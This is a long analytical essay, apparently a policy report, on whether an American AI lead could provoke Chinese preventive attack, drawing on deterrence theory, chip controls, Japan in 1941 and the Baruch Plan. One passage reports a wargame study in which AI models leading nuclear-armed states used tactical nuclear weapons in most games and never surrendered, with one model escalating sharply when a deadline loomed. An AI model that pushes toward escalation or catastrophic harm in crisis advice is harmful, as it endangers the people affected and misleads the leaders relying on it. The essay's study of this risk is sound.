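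Researchers disagree about how well the United States should protect its AI projects. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want a more resilient AI industry, partly so that American leaders keep as many options as possible whatever happens. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want projects to remain open to disruption so that rivals feel safe. Mueller notes that a country can't maximise both. The better choice depends on what Beijing would do once sabotage no longer worked. Resilience would lower the risk if Beijing gave up, but if it still feared for its survival, it might attack openly, or attack before the protections were finished.

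### Whether the cost would be bearable

The United States could destroy China's main cities in retaliation, so a large Chinese attack on American territory looks irrational under almost any assumptions about AI. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that leaders might take that risk again if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself rapidly.

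A rough calculation can combine the four beliefs. It assumes that Beijing considers American domination and nuclear war equally terrible, and it ignores every smaller harm. Attacking then makes sense only if it reduces the chance of domination by more than it increases the chance of nuclear war.

If Chinese leaders thought each of the first three beliefs had a 50% chance of being true, an attack would reduce the chance of domination by 12.5 percentage points (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so an open attack with a 20% chance of leading to nuclear war would not be worth the risk. Hidden sabotage with a 20% chance of working would reduce the chance of domination by 5 points, and would be worth trying if its risk of nuclear war was below 5%. If they became 90% sure of each of the first two beliefs, an open attack with a 50% chance of working would reduce the chance of domination by about 40 points, and the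 20% risk of nuclear war would look acceptable.

These invented numbers illustrate why hidden sabotage is more likely than war. Mueller thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest to deter because the losses would be so obvious. An attacker that expects to escape blame has much less reason to fear retaliation. The danger is that a small hidden attack could escalate into a large, open one.

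Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence affects the first belief as well as the fourth. China has less to lose by waiting if its nuclear weapons will still work in a world of advanced AI, but if AI is going to neutralise them, its ability to threaten the United States is greatest today. The worst case is therefore that Chinese leaders think Fearon is wrong, whether or not he is.

### Two estimates of the risk

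Katzke and Futerman call the race to superintelligence a trap because the assumptions that justify it also give rivals a reason to attack. They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States could hide its progress, which they think is unlikely in a project that needs so many people and so much electricity. Or China could expect to win, but that requires a close race, without the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want to use for safety work.

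The trap arises only if governments firmly hold the assumptions, though. If China thinks superintelligence is possible but far off, it has time to wait and see. The United States could also race because a few of its officials are worried about China, even if most Chinese leaders are not paying attention.

Katzke and Futerman think the two countries could avoid the race, and illustrate this with a simple game. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state does best by holding back whenever it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 8, the chance would have to be more than one in three. If it were more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did. Agreement is therefore possible only if governments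 think that winning alone would be worse than nobody winning, and American leaders don't talk as though they think so.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines the factors that create pressure for preventive attacks. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies these factors to three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would use attacks to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%.

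The two estimates are closer than they look. Delaney's first two figures imply a 42% chance of successful Chinese attacks if the United States races alone, but he includes cyberattacks and expects milder actions to be much more likely than severe ones. The RAND paper's low estimate is for war. Delaney's figures are also personal judgements, and they depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it doubts that the United States will back down.

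The RAND paper also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. In the more likely case, the attacker would be the leader, presumably the United States. This may be because a country that already has AGI knows that it works, while a country that fears a rival's AGI has to guess whether it will. The leader may also think its new capabilities have made an attack easier.

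A shortage of bombs helped restrain the United States during its nuclear monopoly, but a country with AGI might not face a similar limit. If Beijing expected Washington to attack Chinese laboratories to stay ahead, it would have another reason to attack first, so the American lead could prompt either country to attack.

### Evidence from wargames and simulated crises

No country has been through such a crisis, so researchers have tried to learn from wargames. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and her colleagues tested whether fear of a new technology makes people strike first. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), 580 players were split into teams, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a team's own nuclear command system was open to cyberattack and whether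 the team had a cyber weapon to use against the rival's system.

Teams that knew their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they sometimes delegated launch decisions in advance or automated them, which is worrying. The bigger danger came from overconfidence. Teams with a cyber weapon tended to trust it and fought more aggressively against the other side's nuclear forces.

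These results suggest that the danger may come from the leader as much as the laggard. According to the theory of preventive war, a frightened China might attack, but in these games fear mostly made players cautious, while confidence in a technical advantage led them to take risks. However, the players were responding to a weakness in their systems during a crisis, not to years of expected decline. A government that stays calm about a known vulnerability could still panic if it expected to lose its independence.

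Anger may matter more than fear after an attack. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found in 2001 that fearful people were more cautious about risk and angry people more willing to accept it. In an earlier study of war games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, Schneider found that players were reluctant to answer cyberattacks with force. This may be because hidden attacks cause more anxiety than anger. If real leaders react the same way, quiet sabotage of an AI project might not lead to war, but an attack that killed people could.

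In *Intelligence Rising*, another game that is closer to the subject, teams play governments and companies developing advanced AI. According to a report that Katzke and Futerman cite, the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The report draws on what facilitators remembered from 43 sessions. There was no comparison group of teams that faced the same rivalry without AI, so the report can't show how much of the fighting AI caused.

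In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London replaced the human players with AI models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a fictional nuclear-armed state through 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intended action and then chose its actual one, which could be different. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever surrendered.

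One of the models, GPT-5.2, was cautious in games without a deadline and won none of them. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. This looks like the preventive motive of a player who is running out of time to act.

A wargame in which a model is told it will soon lose is weak evidence about how states would act, because the scenario supplies the belief that matters most. Real leaders have to judge from unreliable reports and divided advisers whether they are running out of time to act. The game can show only what players do once they are certain. If players attacked in 90% of such games and a real government had a 5% chance of becoming equally certain, the implied chance of an attack would be 4.5%.

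The models differ from governments in other ways. They learned from a vast amount of text, including nuclear strategy and thrillers in which crises escalate. Nobody dies if they choose badly in a game. They can't delay a decision for a week or send an envoy, and they have no generals who might refuse an order. The 21 games also involved only three models, so they are closer to a study of three players than of 21 governments. Payne's results are less useful as evidence about governments than as a warning about giving such models a role in real crises, where their advice might push leaders towards escalation.

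### How AI could worsen the dispute over Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether it would fight to defend the island. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Such a crisis seems a more plausible route to conflict than a sudden attack on American data centres, because the dispute already exists and both countries' armed forces have planned for a war over the island.

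A war over Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American AI project that was close to success, because the data centres already built would keep working. According to the CFR figures given earlier, the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. Even if a war stopped all growth in American computing power and China's grew by 50% a year from its own factories, China would need about four years to catch up. Taiwan's main chipmaker has also begun producing advanced chips in Arizona. Invading would therefore gain China little if its government feared an AI breakthrough next year, though it might see some benefit if it were worried about the next decade.

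AI could still affect the timing of an attack. Fearon guesses that it will tend to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance and better sensors make them easier to hit. An army invading Taiwan would be more exposed than most, because it would have to cross more than a hundred kilometres of sea. If Chinese commanders believed that American AI would make an invasion impossible in ten years, they would have a reason to invade sooner.

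As a side effect, American chip controls also give China less to lose from a war over Taiwan. If China bought large numbers of Taiwanese AI chips, a war that stopped the factories would cut off its supply, but the controls already block much of this trade. The effect is probably small beside everything else at stake, including China's other trade and the lives of its soldiers.

If a war over Taiwan began for other reasons, AI projects would be obvious targets. Mueller expects that either side might threaten the other's AI industry to apply pressure or weaken its war effort. Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would also seem less outlandish by then. A regional war could therefore lead to an attack on AI infrastructure that neither government would have launched in peacetime.

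### What would change the estimate

The risk that an American AI lead would provoke a Chinese attack currently looks low, mainly because Chinese leaders don't seem to expect a decisive American advantage. The risk could rise quickly if American AI began to improve much faster. Covert interference with American AI laboratories is more likely than war, and some of it may look like ordinary spying.

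| Belief in Beijing | Would raise the risk | Would lower the risk |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive American advantage is coming | American AI speeds up its own research and the gap in models widens year after year | Chinese models stay within a few months of American ones |
| Washington would use it against China | American leaders talk of using AI to change China's government | The United States accepts limits that China can check |
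| Sabotage would stop it | The most important American work depends on a few sites | Computing power and staff are spread across many sites and allied countries |
| The cost is bearable | Hidden attacks on AI companies go unanswered | Both governments can trace attacks quickly and discuss them in private |

A faster Chinese nuclear buildup would be harder to interpret. The US Defense Department estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. If Beijing speeds up this programme and cites American AI as the reason, that would suggest it has begun to expect an American advantage. But a larger and better hidden arsenal would also give China less reason to fear that advantage. The risk of an attack would probably be highest after Chinese leaders had become alarmed and before the new forces were ready.

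## How rising powers behave when they are held back

Data on GDP or computing power can help predict when a rising state will be strong enough to fight, but not what it will do with its strength. China could spend the next ten years trading, building its own chips or preparing for war. Power transition theory attributes the choice to how dissatisfied the state is, which scholars have struggled to measure. Other political scientists have looked more closely at what makes a rising state turn hostile, and much of their work concerns what happens when others hold it back.

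### When a state expects to lose its trade

Trade can give states too much to lose from war, but it can also leave a state so dependent on imports that it will fight for them. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Dale Copeland argues that the outcome depends on whether leaders expect trade to continue. If they do, they keep the peace to protect it, but if they think a supplier will cut them off, they may fight while they are still strong. McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016) debate the theory with him in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*.

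Copeland gives the example of a state that would produce 100 units without trade and produces 110 with it. Its economy has come to rely on imports, so losing them would cut its output to 85. It therefore depends on trade for 25 units, not just for the 10 it gained.

Suppose a war to seize its supplies would leave this state with 92. Peace is worth 110 if trade continues and 85 if it stops, so the state prefers war once it puts the chance of continued trade below 28%. The state can come to prefer war while trade is still at its peak. A state that had never traded would have 100, so it would have no reason to fight.

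Patrick Shea objects in the roundtable that a state can adapt after a cut-off and return to its original level of 100. Copeland replies that recovering helps little if it takes five years and the state's rivals have reached 115 or 130 by then.

Distrust can also escalate through what Copeland calls a trade-security spiral. The dependent state tries to secure its supplies, its supplier becomes alarmed and restricts trade, and the dependent state tries harder. He thinks governments usually foresee this and act with restraint.

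Copeland examined 40 periods of crisis and war between 1790 and 1991 and claims support for his theory in 86.7% of them. Benjamin Fordham's main objection is that the list contains only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. It leaves out Britain and the United States after 1896, for example, when growing trade may have helped to keep the peace. We can't learn from such a list how often states expected to lose their trade but did nothing violent. In *An Economic Theory of War* (2018), Monteiro and Debs add that such theories don't trace expectations to objective features of the international system, which makes the theories hard to use for prediction.

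### Japan under the oil embargo

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the best-known test of the theory. Japan had been fighting a war in China since 1937, which the United States opposed. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, which could stop the sales. Most of the rest came from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

The United States restricted exports to Japan in steps. In 1939 it gave notice that it was ending its commercial treaty with Japan, which left it free to restrict trade from January 1940. In July 1940 President Roosevelt began to require licences to export high-octane aviation fuel and the best scrap iron. When Japanese troops entered northern Indochina in September, the United States banned the export of all scrap iron and steel to Japan. Japan signed its alliance with Germany and Italy the next day. Roosevelt allowed exports of ordinary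 oil for another ten months because he feared that Japan would otherwise invade the Dutch East Indies for oil.

Japan tried to buy more oil from the Dutch East Indies, but the talks failed in June 1941. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the same month, and Japanese leaders debated whether to attack the Soviets from the east or expand south. In July they sent troops into southern Indochina, within reach of Malaya and the Indies. Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch governments did the same. Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt meant to stop all oil sales. American officials refused to release the money Japan needed to pay for oil, so the freeze became a full embargo in August.

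Japan's leaders now had a deadline. At the end of July the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told Emperor Hirohito that the country had enough oil for two years, or for 18 months if it went to war. Each month of negotiation used up about 4% of the reserve, while American shipyards were building a far larger fleet. Japan's chances in a war would only get worse, and Fearon's model predicts an attack in that situation.

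Japan kept negotiating. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe asked to meet Roosevelt, who refused until the two governments had settled the main issues. Konoe resigned in October, and General Hideki Tojo replaced him. In November Japan offered to leave southern Indochina if the United States restored its oil supply and stopped helping China. Washington considered a three-month truce with limited oil sales but dropped the idea. On 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull proposed terms that included a Japanese withdrawal from China and all of Indochina. Japan approved war on 1 December and attacked Pearl Harbor six days later.

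Copeland stresses that Japan moved decisively towards war only in late November, once it was clear that Roosevelt would not relent. The order of events supports him, but there are good reasons to doubt that the embargo turned a peaceful state into an aggressor. Japan had invaded China while American oil was freely available, and Washington imposed the restrictions largely because of Japan's expansion. The embargo forced Japan to choose between oil and empire, and Japan might have recovered its trade by giving up its conquests.

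Copeland accepts that Japan would probably have used restored oil supplies to attack the Soviet Union. He argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions partly to prevent this, since the Soviets were already struggling against Hitler. If so, the embargo had more effect on whom Japan fought and when than on whether it went to war.

Domestic politics matters too. Fordham points out that assassinations had helped produce a group of Japanese leaders so attached to great-power status that they would start a war many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have backed down under the same embargo, and we can't know whether these leaders would have gone to war without it. The case therefore shows that a cut-off can speed up a war that was already likely, but it is much weaker evidence that a cut-off will start one.

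### When a fast riser slows down

Michael Beckley gives more weight to Japan's economic troubles before the embargo. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he argues that the most dangerous states are those that have grown quickly for a long time and then slow down. Rapid growth gives a state the means to expand, raises its citizens' hopes and alarms its rivals. When growth slows, its leaders fear unrest at home and pressure from abroad, and look overseas for markets, resources and prestige before their opportunity disappears.

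In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley identifies nearly a dozen great powers in the past 150 years whose economies grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. He says that none quietly accepted slower growth. The United States built a large navy and took the Philippines and Puerto Rico after its slowdown in the late nineteenth century, and Russia occupied Manchuria.

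How violently rising powers expanded also depended on whether foreign markets were open and how much the state controlled the economy at home. Japan faced closing markets in the 1930s and conquered its neighbours. When its economy slowed again in the 1970s, markets were open, and it bought foreign companies and mines.

A serious objection is that Beckley defines expansion very broadly. If buying American property counts, almost any large economy will look expansionist after a slowdown, and might have looked that way without one. The definition also weakens the comparison with China, because the prediction would be confirmed whether China bought copper mines or invaded another country.

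The choice of cases can also be questioned. Responsible Statecraft's *What if China is not rising, making it more dangerous?* (2022) calls the analogies with Germany and Japan suspect. Beckley drew them in a book with Hal Brands, who regards American advantage as the basis of stability. Germany's economy grew only 2.8% a year on average between 1870 and 1913, and was still growing in the last years before the First World War.

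China meets Beckley's test more clearly. By his figures, its growth fell from 15% in 2007 to 6% in 2019, and the IMF now expects less than 5%. He told Tufts Now (2022) that China had a window this decade for aggression against Taiwan. By his reasoning, chip controls increase this danger because they close a market to a state-led economy that is already slowing. Beckley still wants Washington to weaken selected Chinese capabilities, but he advises against a full technological embargo.

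### Undermining a rival, and explaining why

A rising state doesn't always want to hurt a declining one. In *Partnership or Predation?*, Shifrinson (2020) argues that a rising state first considers whether the declining state could help it against other great powers. It then looks at how well the declining state can defend itself and decides from that how forcefully to act.

| | Declining state is militarily weak | Declining state is militarily strong |
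|---|---|---|
| Useful against other great powers | Strengthen it with major help | Bolster it with limited help |
| Not useful | Relegate it from the great powers quickly | Weaken it gradually |

Shifrinson applies this to the end of the Cold War. The Soviet Union was of no use to Washington against anyone else, but its army was strong, so the United States at first pressed its advantage gently. After communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, Washington pushed for a united Germany inside NATO. Shifrinson also claims that Stalin supported a declining Britain until 1947, hoping to use it against the United States.

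Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, finds this hard to believe because Stalin was then demanding a former Italian colony and a base on the Turkish Straits, both of which threatened British control of the Mediterranean. She also objects more broadly that the same act can look like support, predation or self-interest, so an observer who doesn't know a government's goals can't reliably place the act in the table.

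If China is the rising state, the theory puts it in the bottom right cell. The United States does not help China against another great power and has very strong armed forces, so China should weaken it slowly and avoid a fight. The table also applies to the United States if AI makes it the rising state. US chip controls look like an attempt to gradually weaken a rival that can defend itself. Shifrinson's reasoning suggests that Washington would become much more aggressive if AI ever made China's forces ineffective.

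In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), Stacie Goddard argues that leading states judge what a rising state wants by how it justifies its demands. A rising state that appeals to accepted rules appears to have limited aims, so others accommodate it. It needs language that different audiences can interpret in their own way. Such appeals work best when the leading state believes that its own rules are under attack and wants allies in defending them.

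Goddard's cases are Prussia, the United States, Germany and Japan. American leaders had long accepted that Japan had special interests in Manchuria, so its invasion in 1931 did not in itself greatly surprise them. Goddard thinks they became alarmed when Japan began to justify its actions by talking of a new order in Asia.

In *Roundtable XI-14* (Krebs, Edelstein and colleagues, 2020), critics of Goddard's book doubt that words matter this much. David Edelstein attributes American hostility to China mainly to Chinese conduct in the South China Sea and elsewhere. He also suggests that leaders who want to avoid a damaging confrontation will find reassuring meanings in whatever a rising state says. Goddard replies that leaders do like to delay, but that rhetoric helps determine when they stop.

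### American chip controls

The United States imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and tightened them over the next two years. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump agreed to allow sales of the much stronger H200.

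A Commerce Department rule from January 2026 lets companies apply to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips, the buyer must not use them for military purposes, and China may receive no more than half as many as American customers buy. Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China did not cover Nvidia's newer chips.

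Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China has led to little trade so far. Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, then reportedly approved some purchases with conditions. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China in its forecast for the following quarter.

There is good evidence that American chip export controls have held China back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. An American official estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei's founder said its chips were a generation behind.

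There is also good evidence that the export controls have increased China's drive for substitutes. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero. Revenue at Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, rose more than fortyfold in the first half of 2025. Beijing has reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. But China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and published self-sufficiency targets in 2015, so the controls accelerated an existing policy.

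The effect of American chip controls on China's dissatisfaction is hard to isolate. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression". The controls were five months old by then, but tariffs, Taiwan and American alliances had angered China for years.

China has also retaliated with its own near-monopoly on rare earths. It restricted exports of several of them in April 2025, mainly in response to American tariffs. In September Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and both governments suspended these latest measures for a year. This trade-security spiral stopped roughly as Copeland would expect, because each side could see how much the next step would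 hurt it.

Selling H200s does not by itself restore China's confidence in American supply. By Copeland's reasoning, a buyer cares about next year's shipments as well as this year's, and the US government reversed its policy on H20 sales twice in four months. A Chinese company that relied on American chips again would also depend on the next administration's policy.

Substitutes reduce America's leverage over China, but they could also make war less likely. In the earlier example, suppose the dependent state builds enough of its own industry that losing trade would leave it with 95 instead of 85. Peace is then better than a war worth 92, even if the state is certain that trade will end. Japan never reached this point because its synthetic fuel programme fell far short of its targets.

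China is in a better position than Japan was, because a data centre keeps working for years after the last chip delivery, whereas oil must be replaced as ships burn it. China also has no equivalent of the Dutch oilfields to seize, since Taiwan's chip factories depend on foreign equipment and expertise. The Cairo Review nevertheless warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to AGI. In that case, China would be acting out of fear of American AI rather than because of lost trade.

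### Adoption, open models and a new organisation

China's main AI policy focuses on using the technology. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the AI Plus plan, which aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, science, consumer services and government, and promotes open-source AI. Xi had told the Politburo that April that China should achieve self-reliance in AI and concentrate on applications.

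Chinese companies have reasons of their own to publish model weights. Free models attract developers who might not trust or pay for a Chinese service, and outsiders can run them on chips that the Chinese company doesn't have. Alibaba still keeps its largest Qwen3 model closed, so publishing weights is partly a business strategy that companies can abandon when it is no longer profitable.

China is also trying to shape the rules for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China's accompanying action plan called for shared infrastructure, help for developing countries, common safety standards and a central role for the United Nations. Xi promoted the organisation that November.

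These proposals illustrate the language Goddard describes. Developing countries can read them as an offer of technology, Western researchers as a commitment to safety, and governments worried about American unilateralism as support for the United Nations. Washington's refusal to sign the Paris declaration that February made the contrast with American policy easier to draw. The objection about conduct applies here too, because a government that restricts rare earths for leverage is less convincing when it complains about monopolies.

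| Chinese behaviour | Theory it fits best | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing American chips | Trade expectations, and balancing | The policy began before the controls |
| Restricting rare earths, then pausing | Trade-security spiral | Tariffs started much of the dispute |
| Publishing model weights | Balancing, or gradual weakening of the leader | Companies also do it to win users |
| Setting targets for adoption | Diffusion theory | A shortage of chips leaves fewer alternatives |
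| Proposing a global AI organisation | Goddard's account of justification | Other governments may judge China by its conduct |
| Increasing exports and military pressure on Taiwan as growth slows | Peaking powers | China might do both even if it were growing faster |

### Whether Beijing is racing to superintelligence

Chinese official documents mostly describe a contest for economic and technological strength. The government's 2017 AI plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a Politburo statement in 2023 called for attention to general AI and its risks. The headline targets in the AI Plus initiative are for AI adoption. None of these documents sets a date for superintelligence or describes it as a way to dominate other countries.

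*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that neither the United States nor China has the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. American policy doesn't look like a consistent race either, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on powerful chips. But the evidence on secrecy is becoming less clear, as Chinese authorities have reportedly discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States.

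Other specialists think China is pursuing AGI in ways that Americans are overlooking. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at CSET, point to state-backed research on brain-inspired AI and on systems that learn by acting in the physical world. If they are right, a shortage of chips for language models is a poor measure of China's ambition. Their evidence shows that the state funds several routes to AGI, but not that it is rushing to finish first or expects a decisive advantage.

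Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. DeepSeek describes AGI as its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. Wu had a commercial motive, since Alibaba sells cloud services, and these are company goals rather than a national programme. But the Chinese state could quickly turn them into one, because it has great power over its companies.

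On balance, the public evidence suggests that Beijing wants to lead in AI but is not yet organising a national race to superintelligence. Although a secret programme is possible, a large one would need many of China's scarce chips, and companies would probably notice the shortage. But *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) warns that describing the competition as an arms race can make it one.

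The chip controls make China's intentions harder to read, because a government that wanted superintelligence but lacked chips would also promote cheap models, wide adoption and domestic manufacturing. Large sales of H200s would provide some evidence of whether China emphasizes adoption by preference or because chips are scarce. Preference would look more likely if Chinese companies used the extra chips mainly to serve customers, and scarcity if the state directed most of them to a few enormous training projects.

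## Whether a leading state can bind itself and keep options open

Beijing has just as much trouble judging what the United States intends. A government that planned to share the benefits of AI and one that planned to dominate other countries would both start by building a lead, and would promise to be generous.

Theories of dominance don't predict whether a leading state will keep options open for others or only for itself. Wohlforth explained why nobody would fight a state that was far ahead, and Kindleberger explained why such a state might lend money and keep its market open. Neither argument depends on the leader letting others refuse it. A lead lets a country pause its research, withhold its chips, or threaten and reassure others as it likes. Other countries keep their choices only if something limits the leader, such as their own weapons, the leader's laws, or a promise that the leader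 would seriously harm itself by breaking.

### Ikenberry's bargain

The political scientist G. John Ikenberry made the best-known case that a leading state may accept limits willingly. In *After Victory* (2001), he studied what states do after winning a major war. The winner can dominate the others, withdraw, or practise what he calls strategic restraint. A state that practises restraint agrees to act through institutions, with rules and regular consultation, and weaker states agree in return to support the order. The winner gives up some immediate gains, but it needs to coerce others less, and the rules may still favour it after it has declined.

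Suppose a leading state can take 70 a year from others for ten years but has to spend 20 a year on enforcement, which leaves 50. Under agreed rules it takes 50 and spends 5, which leaves 45. After it weakens, it gets 30 a year if it has dominated the others and 38 if the rules are in place. Restraint leaves it 50 worse off over the first ten years, and it makes up that loss after a little more than six years of decline. A leader that never expected to decline would do better by dominating forever.

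Ikenberry's argument for restraint therefore applies only to a country that expects to lose its lead one day. A country that expects a decisive strategic advantage does not expect to lose it, because such an advantage by definition lasts indefinitely.

Ikenberry compared the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and argued that a leader has more reason to bind itself when its margin of power is large. He also argued that democracies can bind themselves more credibly, because outsiders can watch their politics and because their governments cannot easily reverse course in secret.

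In 1815 Britain gave back many of the colonies it had captured during the wars with Napoleon, and the victors agreed to consult regularly. They admitted France to their meetings in 1818. But they failed to agree on a general guarantee of European borders, and the Russian tsar could change his policy without asking anyone. The great powers still avoided fighting one another for almost four decades.

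The settlement of 1919 was more ambitious and collapsed sooner. President Wilson proposed the League of Nations, while France mainly wanted a firm promise of military help against Germany. Britain and the United States signed treaties promising this help. The US Senate rejected the League and never voted on the French guarantee, and the British promise lapsed because it depended on the American one. Democracy can prevent a country from accepting a commitment, though it may make the commitment more credible once the country has accepted it.

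After 1945 the United States tied itself to the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and, from 1949, NATO. Ikenberry considers this the fullest case of strategic restraint, and he takes NATO's survival after the Cold War as evidence that the institutions had an independent effect.

Realists reply that institutions bind a strong state only while it wishes to be bound. John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) argues that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little effect of their own on what states do. Others, including Randall Schweller, attribute American restraint after 1945 largely to the Soviet threat, which gave the United States a reason to keep its allies content regardless of the rules.

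Realists can cite plenty of examples. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971 without consulting its allies, rejected a World Court judgment over Nicaragua in 1986, and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval. Since 2019 the World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases because the United States has refused to approve new judges.

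But in December 2003 President Bush withdrew tariffs on imported steel after the same organisation ruled against them. The ruling gave the European Union a legal right to retaliate, and the EU's market was large enough for retaliation to hurt the United States. Institutions seem to limit a leader best when their other members have some power to punish it. An AI lead large enough to remove that power would also weaken the institutions.

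### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The idea came from advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who proposed an international authority that would control uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. The authority would spread these plants across several countries, so if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and plants of their own.

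The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations that June, adding penalties that no country could veto. Under his plan, the United States would destroy its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

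The main obstacle was the order of the steps, because each government wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and hand over its nuclear programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

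After destroying its bombs, the United States would also still have known how to make them. Suppose the agreement had later collapsed, and the United States needed one year to build a new bomb while the Soviet Union needed four. The United States would have had a three-year lead even if it had complied fully. The Soviet Union could remove that lead only by learning to build a bomb itself, and its scientists started their first reactor within a week of the UN vote.

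American conduct during the talks didn't help. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946. On 1 August President Truman signed a law that barred sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Stalin may have been determined to build his own bomb whatever Washington offered, so we can't tell whether a better plan would have succeeded.

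A similar offer about AI would be harder to verify, because a country can dismantle a bomb in front of inspectors but can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

### Promises that have to survive a shift in power

Patell and Guest look for promises that the United States could make before it gained a decisive advantage and would still keep afterwards. They use "restraint" to mean a decision not to threaten another country's survival, even if American AI made such a threat easy. They don't ask the United States to give up its lead.

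They identify two obstacles. The *power shift* problem is that a penalty large enough to deter the United States today may look trivial once AI has made it much richer and stronger. The *type shift* problem is that American intentions may change, either because new leaders take office or because the prospect of so much power changes the current leaders.

Some kinds of promise hold up much better than others when power shifts. In their model, an aggressive leader gains something, say 100, by dominating its rival, while a restrained leader gains nothing.

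| Promise | Aggressive leader's payoff if it dominates | Payoff if it holds back | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 20 for breaking the promise | 80 | 0 | Dominates |
| Penalty of 120 for breaking the promise | −20 | 0 | Holds back |
| 120 spent in advance and never returned | −20 | −120 | Dominates |
| Deposit of 120, returned for good behaviour | −20 | 0 | Holds back |

The first two rows are examples of *tying hands*, which means arranging to face a penalty for breaking a promise later. A state usually does this by promising in public, which puts its reputation at risk. This works only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from dominating. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States benefited, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish the United States.

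The third row is a *sunk cost*, a loss the leader takes whatever it does later. It fails because it doesn't change which choice is better at the end, and it doesn't reveal the leader's intentions either. If war would mean a loss of 50, a restrained leader would give up as much as 50 to prevent it. An aggressive leader would give up as much as 150, since avoiding war also gives it the chance to gain 100. The aggressive leader would therefore be willing to make any gesture that the restrained one would make.

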